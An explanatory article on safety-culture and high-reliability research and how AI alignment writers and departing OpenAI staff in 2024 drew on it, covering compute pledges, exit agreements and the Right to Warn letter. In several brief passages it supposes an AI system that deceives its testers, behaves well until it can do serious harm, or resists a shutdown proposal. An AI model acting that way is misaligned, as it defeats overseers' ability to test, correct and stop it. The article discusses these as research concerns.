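# Organizational safety culture in AI alignment discussion after the 2024 resignations

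## What safety culture and high reliability mean

AI alignment is the research and practice of making AI systems pursue the goals that their developers or users intend. Much of this research takes place inside frontier AI companies, the few firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train the most capable general-purpose models. Several safety staff left OpenAI in 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety culture there had given way to products. Researchers have studied safety culture for almost forty years, mostly in nuclear power, aviation and medicine. How much has their work informed the argument about AI companies, and does it apply to them?

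Safety teams at these companies do alignment research, test new models for dangerous abilities and design safeguards against misuse. The companies also sell the models, and their executives decide how many people and how much computing power a safety team gets, and whether a researcher's concern will delay a launch. A safety team can therefore do good research and still change little, so a dispute about AI safety can become a dispute about management. Safety culture here means the shared priorities, habits and expectations that determine how an organization treats danger when safety competes with other goals.

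### The nuclear industry's definition

The term "safety culture" comes from the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts that advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The panel introduced it in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident and used it again in 1988 in a set of basic principles for nuclear plants. Engineers began to use the term widely before it had an agreed meaning, which the panel tried to settle in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), better known as INSAG-4. The report defined safety culture as the traits and attitudes, in an organization and its people, that give nuclear safety issues first priority and as much attention as their importance demands.

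On this definition, a safety culture has two components. Management builds a framework of policies, resources and lines of responsibility, and staff respond to that framework in their daily work. The panel thought good procedures were not enough if people carried them out mechanically. It thought staff should also ask what could go wrong, stop and think when something unexpected happens, and pass on what they know.

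Attitudes are hard to inspect, and the panel foresaw that everyone in the industry would claim to work this way already. It therefore listed signs that a reviewer could look for:

- A written policy puts safety above production and project schedules where they conflict.
- Large organizations run independent internal units that watch over safety work and report to senior management.
- Safety staff have enough colleagues and money to do their work without undue haste.
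- Incentives at a plant depend on safety performance as well as output.
- When safety concerns delay the restart of a reactor, managers tell worried staff plainly that safety comes first.

The panel said managers should treat an error mainly as experience others can learn from, and should encourage people to report their own mistakes. It said managers should still discipline gross negligence and repeated failings, but never in a way that teaches staff to hide errors.

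INSAG-4 records the agreed view of a group of experts. It does not compare plants or measure effects, so managers can learn what the panel considered good practice, but not how many accidents that practice prevents. The idea of safety culture still spread. In his foreword to the IAEA's *INSAG-15*, a later and more practical guide, the agency's director general Mohamed ElBaradei described safety culture as a vital part of safety discussions in many industries.

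### The Berkeley studies

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another will produce accidents as a matter of course. While the nuclear experts were drawing lessons from a disaster, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, were studying why some organizations of this kind seemed to escape accidents. *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts's later history of the project, names three places that the group studied: US Navy aircraft carriers, the federal air traffic control system and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant of the Californian utility Pacific Gas and Electric. (An early article from the project instead gives the utility's management of its power grid as the third case.) The researchers relied on long observation. Roberts explains that interviews and questionnaires were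 of little use at first because a researcher has to know roughly what is going on before she can ask good questions.

The carriers were the most extreme case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts described their time aboard two of them, under four captains, in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987). Half the officers left each year, almost the entire crew changed every forty months or so, and many of the sailors were young and new to the work. Yet the crews launched and recovered aircraft on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel and weapons.

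The arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing plane, illustrates the researchers' findings. Before each landing the crew must set four separate engines for the aircraft's weight and speed, and a wrong setting can tear off the tailhook or let the plane roll into the sea. By April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* had made 250,000 such landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced deck crew put the number of serious errors across the whole fleet at six or seven in twenty years, and the researchers estimated a rate of about one in a million, relying partly on memory. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that somebody corrected in time, so nobody can tell how often the checks were needed.

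Rochlin and his colleagues credited this performance to constant training, overlapping checks and a readiness to set rank aside when events moved fast. They also observed a carrier that lost two weeks of its preparation period to save money and had to finish training during a demanding exercise. Risks to people and equipment rose visibly, and morale fell. The researchers thought the Navy's "can-do" spirit made matters worse because it left officers reluctant to admit that a ship was not ready.

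The group came to call an organization a high-reliability organization, or HRO, if it runs hazardous, complex operations for long periods with very few serious accidents. Roberts reproduces six criteria that Rochlin drew up in 1993. An HRO must stay reliable to keep its permission to operate, and it must also deliver the service that the public expects. It cannot easily trade a little safety for a little more output. It avoids learning by trial and error, because its first error may end its operations. It has to manage its technology in real time, through events that nobody can fully foresee. If service or safety slips, outsiders notice and complain almost at once. Several of these criteria concern the organization's environment more than its managers' actions. A company whose customers and regulators cannot see its failures would not meet the criteria, however careful its staff.

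### Five principles

The Berkeley cases describe a few workplaces in detail. Perrow, the political scientist Scott Sagan and the engineer Nancy Leveson have all disputed how much other organizations can learn from these cases. Most people who now speak of high reliability know the idea through a short list that Karl Weick, who joined the Berkeley group early on, published in 1999 with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld. They wrote about how people in reliable organizations think and pay attention together, which they called collective mindfulness. The carrier study predates the list by twelve years and does not use its headings, but it describes practices that fit most of them.

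*Preoccupation with failure* means that people treat every lapse as a possible symptom of wider trouble, and grow more wary when nothing has gone wrong for a while. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of the 1999 paper, mentions a sailor who reported losing a tool and earned a commendation, although his report grounded all aircraft. The same attitude applies to near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not. AHRQ, the US government agency for health care quality research, explains that people in an HRO use a near miss to look for weak points rather than as evidence that the system is safe.

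*Reluctance to simplify* means continuing to consider more than one account of a situation and double-checking what colleagues report. On the carriers, officers representing maintenance, ordnance, the squadrons and other units negotiated the next day's flying plan, and each resisted demands that would endanger their own unit's safety or later performance. A senior officer imposed a decision only when they deadlocked, which was rare. This process takes time, but a plan that has withstood objections from several departments is less likely to depend on one department's view of the ship.

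*Sensitivity to operations* is close attention to what is happening at the front line now, rather than what was planned. During a carrier landing, almost everyone involved talks and listens on several channels, and as many as a dozen people may follow the arresting-gear settings. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced crew hardly listened to the words but reacted at once to anything that departed from the routine.

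*Commitment to resilience* is the capacity to contain a surprise and recover from it. Aircraft carriers run some units below full capacity so that those units can absorb the work of one that fails. Most officers know several jobs besides their own. Each task in the combat control room has a backup elsewhere on the carrier or on another ship in its group.

The last principle, *deference to expertise*, was called "underspecification of structures" in the original 1999 paper, according to The Field Guide, and Weick and Sutcliffe later recast the idea. It means that decisions move to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever that person's rank. Roberts limits this to emergencies and periods of intense activity, since routine decisions in the organizations she studied followed the hierarchy. Her team's best example is the flight deck, where even the lowest-ranking sailor has the authority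 and the duty to suspend flight operations if he sees danger, without asking anyone first. Superiors may review his judgement afterwards, but they do not punish him for being wrong, and they often congratulate him in public when he is right.

The flight-deck rule gives a junior person real power, which a general invitation to "speak up" does not. Sailors will sometimes halt operations for no good reason, and the Navy accepts that disruption in advance. Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) describe the reverse of all five habits in organizations that failed. These organizations overlooked small failures, accepted simple diagnoses, took frontline work for granted, and treated recovery as routine, and their experts deferred to authorities.

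### Reason and Westrum on the flow of information

All of these habits depend on information reaching someone who will act on it, and the British psychologist James Reason made this the centre of his account. *Achieving a safe culture* (Reason, 1998) starts from the problem that when safety measures work, nothing happens, and people come to assume that nothing will. Modern plants also have many layers of defence, which Reason pictured as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes. Some holes come from errors at the front line. Others come from earlier decisions by designers and managers, and may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens only when the holes line up. Reason argued that culture matters so much in these systems because hardly anything else affects every layer at once.

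His examples concern known problems that nobody fixed. Before the British bank Barings collapsed, its London managers had noticed that tens of millions of pounds were missing from the Singapore office's accounts. The group's treasurer later admitted that balancing the books should have come first, "but there was always something else more pressing". The story illustrates the theory but doesn't test it, because an investigator who looks back from a collapse will nearly always find a neglected warning.

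Reason's remedy was an *informed culture*, in which the people who run a system have up-to-date knowledge of the human, technical and organizational factors that determine its safety. *The case for change*, a 2022 article on aviation workers, lists four other elements he associated with it: a reporting, a just, a flexible and a learning culture. In a reporting culture, people tell the organization about their errors and near misses. They will do so only if they expect fair treatment, which a just culture provides. Reason (2000), in *Human error*, defined a just culture as a shared understanding of the line between blameless and blameworthy acts. It punishes recklessness but not honest error. A flexible culture can shift from the ordinary chain of command to the judgement of specialists when danger or workload rises, much as the carriers did. A learning culture draws the right conclusions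 from its reports and makes the necessary changes.

In practice, a just culture comes close to an amnesty. Reason, commenting on an aviation guide to the subject, estimated that airlines and similar organizations had judged about 10 per cent of the actions behind bad events culpable. If that is about right, staff can report the great majority of unsafe acts without fear, and their reports help the organization remember what went wrong. By contrast, Reason quotes the engineer Grigori Medvedev, who recalled that in the Soviet nuclear industry before Chernobyl, nobody told anyone else about accidents at power stations for 35 years, so nobody learned from them.

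Reason also advised managers who want to change a culture to start with the organization's structures and practices, which he thought were easier to change than adults' attitudes. People who start to act differently may come to think differently. On this view, a new reporting channel or a new right to stop work can help change a culture, provided that staff use it and see results.

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted whole organizations by how they handle information. In *A typology of organisational cultures* (2004), written for a medical audience, he distinguished pathological, bureaucratic and generative cultures. In his view, these cultures come from whatever preoccupies the leaders, because the workforce responds to it. Leaders who care most about their personal needs produce a pathological culture, those who defend departmental turf produce a bureaucratic one, and those who concentrate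 on the mission produce a generative one. Geraghty's *Westrum’s Organisational Cultural Typologies* reprints the comparison, part of which follows.

| | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who bring bad news | Leaders "shoot" them | Leaders neglect them | Leaders train them |
| Response to failure | Scapegoating | Justice | Inquiry |
| Contact between departments | Leaders discourage it | Leaders tolerate it | Leaders encourage it |
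| New ideas | Leaders crush them | They cause problems | Leaders put them into practice |

The bureaucratic type, in the middle column, is the easiest to overlook. A bureaucratic organization may have a safety department, a complaints procedure and no wish to punish anyone, and still fail to act on a warning because handling it is nobody's job. Westrum wrote that case studies and some systematic research supported a link between these types and actual safety, but that it needed more work before anyone could call it definitive.

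### Safety climate surveys

Researchers usually compare organizations by surveying their staff. They use the term *safety climate* for what staff say about how much safety matters in their workplace. A typical survey asks people how strongly they agree, on a scale from one to five, with statements such as that managers here would accept a delay for safety's sake. The researchers average each team's answers and check that its members broadly agree, since an average of sharply opposed answers doesn't describe a shared view. Then they compare teams, or managers with frontline staff, or the same workplace a year later, and they may also compare the scores with accident records.

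INSAG-4 contains questions that could be turned into such statements. It suggests that reviewers find out whether staff follow procedures even when quicker methods exist, and whether managers and colleagues respect a good attitude to safety. However, the panel meant its questions for conversation and self-examination, and a survey score captures only what people perceive and are willing to write down at one moment. Staff who fear for their jobs may give the answers they think management wants, so surveys of this kind normally promise anonymity.

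Incident counts can mislead badly, even though they look more objective. The 1999 paper on mindfulness drew on Amy Edmondson's study of hospital nursing units, which found that the better-led units reported *more* errors. The Field Guide explains that nurses in those units were more open about mistakes, not more prone to them. An outsider who has only the number of reports cannot tell whether a low number comes from a safe workplace or from one where staff are afraid to report mistakes.

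## How alignment researchers wrote about organizations before May 2024

AI researchers were drawing on the research on aircraft carriers and nuclear plants well before the resignations of May 2024. In a short note, *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, Dietterich (2018) listed the five principles of Weick and his colleagues and argued that any organization using AI for dangerous work must become a high-reliability organization (HRO). Over the next five years, researchers who feared catastrophe from advanced AI returned to this literature several times. At first they wrote mostly about the organizations that use or oversee AI systems, but by 2022 they had turned to the companies that train them.

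### Users and overseers

Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, pointed out that a human organization deploys every AI system, and that powerful technology magnifies that organization's mistakes. He took an example from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. The crew of the USS *Vincennes*, a cruiser with an automated defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner by mistake and killed everyone aboard. The US Navy later adopted high-reliability organization (HRO) practices on its Aegis cruisers.

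Dietterich wanted engineers to design software that helps a human team follow the five principles, for instance by watching for near misses and passing each problem to the person best qualified to handle it. He also thought that nobody should deploy AI where the people around it have no chance of working reliably. The South Wales police had tried face recognition at 15 public events. They caught 234 people with outstanding warrants, but the software also raised 2,451 false alarms, so about 91 per cent of its alarms were wrong. Dietterich thought a police force could cope with that rate if staff checked every alarm, but an officer relying on face recognition in a body camera could not when facing someone who may be armed.

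His last proposal was that AI systems should monitor their human colleagues for overconfidence, complacency and hubris, and have the power to halt operations, something like the deck sailor's right to suspend flights. The proposal assumes that people can trust the software's judgement, which alignment researchers were still trying to make possible.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) describes 29 directions for technical research that might make human extinction less likely. In one section, Critch and Krueger considered how several companies or governments could jointly govern a powerful AI system, and looked for precedents in dangerous industries. They cited Perrow and others on failures, and Dietterich and the HRO studies on successes, including one study of a large Californian fire department.

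Critch and Krueger suggested that somebody might one day turn HRO findings into quantitative principles for AI systems that answer to several people or institutions at once. They did not tell AI companies to adopt HRO practices. Two of their other ideas resemble what safety-culture researchers recommend, although they did not present them that way. One was to let every member of a diverse oversight committee start a shutdown. The other concerned a committee member who suspects that a system is misaligned but hesitates to propose switching it off, because the system might learn of the proposal and make a shutdown harder. Hospital staff may similarly keep quiet because they fear a manager.

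In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) drew on both sides of the older dispute between Perrow and the Berkeley HRO researchers. They agreed with Perrow that complexity leads to accidents, and expected AI to make systems harder for their operators to understand. They also adopted the HRO researchers' idea that an organization can centralize its goals and culture while letting people on the spot make decisions.

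Williams and Yampolskiy followed earlier scholars in reconciling the two theories. Staff in a reliable organization gradually drop the parts of written procedure that seem to waste time, which researchers call practical drift. This may do no harm for years, until an unusual mission or a run of failures forces everyone to coordinate closely again and they no longer know how. Williams and Yampolskiy wanted developers to look for such conditions in advance, as well as for the root cause after an accident. They also reviewed 92 incidents in a public database of AI failures and found some malicious intent in only eight. Reported incidents may not represent AI failures in general, but the count suggests that accidents deserved at least as much study as misuse.

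### Yudkowsky's six dimensions

*Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, the best-known attempt to describe a trustworthy AI developer, did not explicitly draw on this research. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment groups, wrote it in November 2017 for an AI researcher who had asked what a good project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) would look like. AGI means AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. Yudkowsky rated such projects on six qualities, with levels running from "token" through "improving" to "adequate" and, for some qualities, "excellent". The table paraphrases the lowest level and the one he considered sufficient.

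| Dimension | Token | Adequate |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Opponents of alignment work do not hold power | Everyone up to the board understands how hard and dangerous alignment is |
| Research closure | Researchers can withhold risky findings, at some personal cost | Everyone accepts secrecy, and staff see only what they need |
| Operational security | Strangers cannot wander through the building | Even major governments could not easily steal the code unnoticed |
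| Commitment to the common good | Leaders make vague promises about sharing the benefits | Leaders put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their own good ideas |
| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that AI will not simply obey them | A technical lead with deep understanding has almost unlimited influence |
| Resources | The project can attract more money and researchers | The project is two years ahead of everyone else |

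A nuclear inspector would recognize parts of this list, such as leaders who accept that the work is dangerous and staff who expect trouble they cannot yet see. Research closure would be less familiar, since Reason and Westrum wanted information to flow. Yudkowsky wanted to restrict it even inside the project because he expected someone to use leaked code to build an AI that destroyed the world. A company that takes both views seriously has to decide which employees may hear about a problem.

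In Yudkowsky's account, safety also depended on a handful of individuals. He knew of no clear instructions that would help a project with a poor alignment mindset improve. In practice, he wrote, a new project would have to trust him, his colleague Nate Soares, or possibly the researcher Paul Christiano. The INSAG-4 panel had listed signs of a good safety culture that an outside reviewer could look for, but Yudkowsky doubted that most people could tell useful paranoia from empty statements about risk. If he was right, checklists and audits would miss the quality he thought mattered most.

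He placed OpenAI and DeepMind, the leading developers of 2017, near the bottom for alignment mindset. He added that if he had enough money and wanted a serious project to come out of OpenAI, he would probably start by taking the researchers who could pass a screening and founding a separate organization with them.

### The company as a high-reliability organization

In his 2022 post *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, Raymond Arnold asked whether AI companies could learn from high reliability organizations (HROs). Arnold works on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the alignment discussion takes place. He credited conversations with Andrew Critch and pointed readers to the ARCHES report. He described the post as rough notes from a shallow dive, based on about ten hours of research. For the five HRO principles, he relied largely on a published summary of Weick and Sutcliffe's book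 *Managing the Unexpected*.

He thought some of the book's advice, such as tracking failures, auditing current practice and refusing to oversimplify, would suit AI companies. He was less sure about deference to expertise. The person who knows most about a problem on a flight deck usually wants to prevent an accident, but the person who knows most about building an AI model may not think much about how it could go wrong. Deferring to that person could make matters worse.

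Arnold also doubted that the classic cases were the right comparison, since their crews learn of mistakes much faster than AI researchers do. He suspected that engineers who design new aircraft, or biologists who work with dangerous organisms, would be a closer match, but he had not found good material on either. The book also recommends cultural changes without reporting what happened when organizations tried them. He found a hospital group that claimed striking results, but he was openly sceptical of them.

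In March 2023 Arnold applied these ideas to a plan he called carefully bootstrapped alignment. A company that follows it uses today's AI systems to help align slightly more capable ones, and then repeats the process. He had heard a version at a conference, and thought OpenAI's published alignment plan was broadly similar. Most of the debate was about whether the method could work technically, but Arnold assumed it could and asked what the company would have to be like.

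He concluded that before every increase in capability, somebody would have to ask whether the next model was safe to run, and that the company would have to be able to stop indefinitely if nobody had a good answer. Everyone with power, including senior engineers, would have to treat readiness to stop as a main part of the job. Arnold gave several reasons to expect trouble:

- Careful work is slow and irritating, and employees who do not believe in the danger will look for ways around it.
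- Engineers have seen safety procedures that achieved nothing, so they may distrust useful ones.
- The signs that it is time to pause are subtle, and people easily overlook a sign that would make them abandon a major plan.
- During a pause, staff with nothing to do put pressure on managers, especially if they fear for their jobs.
- Researchers who disagree with a pause can resign and continue the same work at a less careful company.

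These reasons came mainly from Arnold's experience as a manager and from conversations, not from a study of AI companies. He also talked to someone who had worked in a biological laboratory, where the rules are far stricter than in AI. This person said that workers did as little for safety as they could get away with, and that managers tried to get their laboratory put in the least demanding safety category. One account cannot show how laboratories generally behave, but the behavior it describes resembles the mechanical compliance that INSAG-4 warned about.

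Arnold advised the founders of new AI companies to stay small until they had a good culture and knew how to preserve it as they grew. He told large companies to start changing at once, because the hospital group had needed about eight years and some forecasters expected AGI sooner than that.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks et al., 2023) has a chapter on organizational risk that discusses safety culture and high-reliability organizations (HROs). Hendrycks and colleagues also explained that a company might find it hard to act on such advice because careful developers are slower and risk losing the market to careless ones. They compared this with Ford's plan to design and build the Pinto in only 25 months to meet foreign competition. The car's fuel tank could explode when another car hit it from behind. They also cited Boeing, which rushed out a new aircraft to compete with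 Airbus. After inadequate testing and pilot training, two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

Their AI example was Anthropic, founded by safety-focused employees who had left OpenAI, much as Yudkowsky had imagined in 2017. Hendrycks and colleagues thought the company had come to see commercial work as necessary and was now adding to the competition itself. They concluded that employees' sincere concern for safety "do[es] not stand a chance" against competitive pressure. Their examples do not support so strong a conclusion, since Ford and Boeing had competitors that faced similar pressure and did not build the same faults. If Hendrycks and colleagues were even partly right, though, hiring people who care about safety would not be enough to secure any company's safety culture.

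### Safety beyond the model

Another group of writers came to the subject of organizations through system safety, the engineering discipline that treats safety as a property of a whole system, including its people and management. They thought AI safety researchers were studying too small a part of the problem. In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe (2022) drew seven lessons from the work of Nancy Leveson, the engineer who also criticized the HRO studies. He complained that recent work under the name "AI Safety" concentrated on the technical parts of AI, such as the objective a model pursues, with too little about how people use it.

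Roel Dobbe, of Delft University of Technology, illustrated this with software that predicts crime. Engineers may remove some measurable bias from the model's output, but no change to the model alone can keep the bias out. If officers still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already police heavily, the arrest records will be biased, and a model trained on those records will learn the bias again.

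Dobbe's alternative begins by identifying hazards, which are conditions the system must never enter because they could lead to an accident. Designers then set limits to keep the system out of those conditions and assign someone to enforce each limit. Some limits belong in software and others in company rules or the law. Dobbe's forms of control also included a culture in which people report problems. In a fatal 2016 crash, a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway in Florida. The vision system could not recognize the lorry, and investigators also found that Tesla's design let drivers stop paying attention for long periods. Dobbe suggested that Tesla needed either to make such crossings detectable or to restrict the system to places where its errors could not cause a crash.

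Some system-safety writers drew on the HRO research. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a more recent paper in this tradition, cites Roberts for the finding that organizations can sometimes perform safely with unreliable technical parts if they actively manage those parts' weaknesses.

Security specialists took up related ideas. In March 2023 the security company Trail of Bits published Heidy Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. That month it also announced a new AI practice that would combine methods from safety and security engineering, which it described in *We need a new way to measure AI security* (2023). In comments to a US government agency that cite Khlaaf's paper, Trail of Bits called for assessing the whole system and how each subsystem contributes to its trustworthiness.

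In March 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without knowing where and how people will use it. Their main example was phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure someone to a harmful web page. The email may look like any other message about a deadline, and the model has no access to the linked page, so it could refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore wanted most defences against misuse to sit outside the model, in email filters for example. They also wanted outsiders to lead the search for dangerous uses, because a company that finds one it cannot prevent may have to admit that it is releasing the model anyway.

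They said their argument mainly concerned misuse, and they thought it applied less strongly to accidents. They also accepted that a model should refuse to produce some material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the context. Cullen (2024) replied on 2 May in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that safety measures sometimes belong in the model and sometimes in the surrounding system, and that blanket rules do not help anyone choose.

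Cullen's position fits alignment better. An obedient model that writes a persuasive email becomes dangerous when a criminal uses it, but a model that deceives the people testing it could be dangerous in many settings, so researchers have good reason to study that tendency in the model itself. The company still has to decide how long to test, who sees the results and whether a bad result stops a launch. The critics were right that work on the model cannot settle those questions, though only Dobbe among them said much about culture.

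### Why so few people took it up

One explanation for the field's neglect of organizations was that alignment researchers heavily emphasized theoretical and technical thinking, at the expense of practical questions about organizations, policy and publicity. A reader of Arnold's 2023 essay attributed this observation to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and agreed with it. Dobbe had made much the same complaint from outside the field. The ARCHES report supports this explanation to some extent, since Critch and Krueger knew the HRO studies well but still discussed them mainly as possible material for technical research.

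Some alignment researchers also had a principled reason not to draw on research about organizational safety. A background note at the head of Yudkowsky's text compares AI developers to Luigi Cadorna, an Italian general of the First World War who kept ordering frontal attacks on defended trenches because he did not see that warfare had changed. The note concludes that AGI is so unlike earlier problems that it needs a new approach. Researchers who believed this would not expect to learn much from how aircraft carriers and other existing organizations manage safety.

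Yudkowsky's text also had few readers at first, because MIRI did not publish it until May 2022, four and a half years after he wrote it. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, explained in a comment on the post that staff had wanted to release it for years but had never produced a revision they liked. They eventually published the draft almost unedited.

Narayanan and Kapoor thought people focused on models because it was convenient to believe that safety was a property of a model. If it were, they wrote, a company could test for it before release, researchers could improve it with methods they already knew, and everyone could tell who was to blame for a failure.

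Arnold had the most direct contact with the companies. Researchers and managers there told him that organizational problems were hard and deserved thought. He got the impression that they would put the subject among their top seven priorities, but he thought it would be neglected unless it was in the top three. After writing the 2023 essay, he spent a couple of months trying to find out why safety-minded staff at DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not put more emphasis on high reliability. His effort "petered out", as he put it in the self-review added to *High Reliability Orgs, and AI Companies*, and he doubted it had made much difference.

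He did see one hopeful sign in a policy Anthropic had published, which required stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. Its levels reminded him of biological laboratories' safety levels. But he could not decide whether the policy had real force or was an elaborate way of looking safe.

These explanations all come from people promoting a cause, who may have exaggerated how little others cared. The dates are clearer, and they show that the staff who left OpenAI in May 2024 did not introduce this research to AI, though they may have brought it a wider audience. By 2018, Dietterich had urged organizations that use AI to become high-reliability organizations, and Arnold was asking AI companies about high reliability in 2023.

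## What departing staff said in 2024

The employees who publicly explained why they left OpenAI in 2024 talked more about its management than about any particular AI model. William Saunders resigned in February, Daniel Kokotajlo in April, Jan Leike and Gretchen Krueger in May, and Miles Brundage in October.

All of them left after a struggle for control of the company. In November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, but he returned within days after pressure from investors and employees. Fortune (2024) reported that the directors who had removed him mostly had technical or academic backgrounds, and that people from technology and business then replaced them.

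### Computing power for the Superalignment team

OpenAI created the Superalignment team in July 2023 to find out how to align AI systems much more capable than people. Leike led it with Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder and its chief scientist. In AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), a podcast interview, Leike said the team wanted to train an AI system to do alignment research about as well as a human. That system would then work out how to align superintelligence, but the team would first have to align the system itself. This version of carefully bootstrapped alignment needed a lot of computing power, or compute, because the team would have to train and study large models.

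OpenAI publicly promised the team 20 per cent of its compute, but accounts of the promise differ. The law professor Peter Salib, in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024), took it to mean 20 per cent of the company's computing resources. The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities* (2024) described it as 20 per cent of the compute available at the time. A commenter quoted in the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's round-up *OpenAI: Exodus* (2024) gave the terms as 20 per cent of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date", for use over the next four years.

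Under that last wording, the promised compute stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's compute increased tenfold, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be a fiftieth of the new total, so OpenAI could have kept its promise while the team's share shrank every year.

OpenAI may not have kept even that promise. A team member told TechCrunch that the company often refused requests for a fraction of the promised compute, and that this blocked the team's work. The team lasted only about ten months of the planned four years, so a small allocation at the start would not by itself have broken the pledge. OpenAI would still have had to explain why it refused compute that the team needed for its research.

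Leike posted a statement on 17 May, the day after his last day at work. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, had found its research harder and harder to do and had sometimes struggled for compute, but he did not mention the pledge. He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time, until they reached a breaking point. Newspapers most often quoted his claim that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He did not say which processes or products he meant, or cite any research on safety culture.

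Jan Leike's list of neglected work included security, monitoring, confidentiality and the effects of AI on society, as well as his own team's research. He wanted OpenAI to become a company that puts safety first, and he told its employees that they could "ship" the cultural change it needed. INSAG-4 would place the responsibility for that change on management first. Leike did not ask for new rules, or for safety staff to have the power to delay a launch.

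Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had a lot more to do, and said the company was committed to doing it. On 18 May he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a longer answer, which Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns* (2024) gives in full. They pointed out that OpenAI had called early for international governance of AGI and had adopted a Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing dangerous capabilities. They also described the work that had gone into making GPT-4 safe, and said that since its launch staff had used lessons from customers' experience to improve the model's behaviour and catch abuse.

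Releasing systems in steps and correcting problems as they appear in use is called iterative deployment. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), Altman had come to see it as the best way to make AI safe, because widespread use would expose flaws quickly. Leike's team was preparing for systems for which this might not work. If an AI system behaved well until it had an opportunity to do serious harm, its developers could learn little from its earlier use.

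Altman and Brockman did not mention the compute pledge or Leike's disagreement with them. Zvi thought their answer contained nothing new. They did write that they were not sure when future systems would meet OpenAI's safety bar, and that it was fine if this delayed releases. That bears directly on Leike's charge about products and resembles one of INSAG-4's signs of a good culture. But they did not say who could order a delay or what evidence would justify one. By then OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team and spread its work across the company.

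### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, gave a different reason for leaving. He told Vox that he had hoped the company would behave more responsibly as it got closer to AGI, and that he gradually lost trust in its leaders as it became clear to him that it would not. His remarks appear in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI* (2024), a running chronology on LessWrong.

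Another former OpenAI employee later said in an online discussion that distrust of the leadership had been a significant reason for leaving, but bad safety policies had not. This person added that it was very hard to know which safety policies a company should have at that stage. A complaint about trust is difficult for outsiders to check because it concerns what leaders will do in the future.

OpenAI also gave departing staff a strong reason not to criticize it. The Vox journalist Kelsey Piper obtained the company's exit paperwork, and Zvi quotes her account of it. Much of an employee's pay was a form of equity, and staff agreed when they joined that they would lose the equity they had earned unless they signed a "general release" within sixty days of leaving. Such a release normally only waives legal claims, but OpenAI's also contained a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not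 to criticize the company. The agreement covered even criticism based on public information, and it barred the person from revealing that it existed.

Kokotajlo refused to sign and gave up equity that made up 85 per cent of his family's net worth, by Zvi's account. That is good evidence that he was sincere, although he could still have misjudged the company.

Altman answered that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He wrote that the provision should never have been in the documents, that he had not known about it, and that it embarrassed him. The LessWrong chronology argues that the important question was whether OpenAI had threatened to take people's equity, not whether it had done so. OpenAI soon began to withdraw these terms, but they make the early departures hard to interpret. Saunders, who resigned in February, said "no comment" when asked why, and outsiders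 could not tell whether he had no complaint or was afraid to voice one.

On 4 June, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. The AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. Leike's and Krueger's names do not appear on it.

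The signatories argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems but have only weak duties to tell governments about them, and no duty to tell the public. Employees are therefore among the few people who can hold the companies to account, and confidentiality agreements stop them from speaking. Ordinary whistleblower laws do not help much, because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts. An employee who believed that a launch was reckless but lawful might have no protection at all. The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

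1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with pay they have already earned.
2. It will provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organization, and staff will be able to verify that it is anonymous.
3. It will support a culture of open criticism, in which staff may also raise concerns with the public if they protect trade secrets.
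4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the most demanding for a company, but the signatories said that once an adequate anonymous process exists, employees should try it before they publish anything confidential. A company that wants to prevent leaks would therefore have a reason to build a channel its staff trust.

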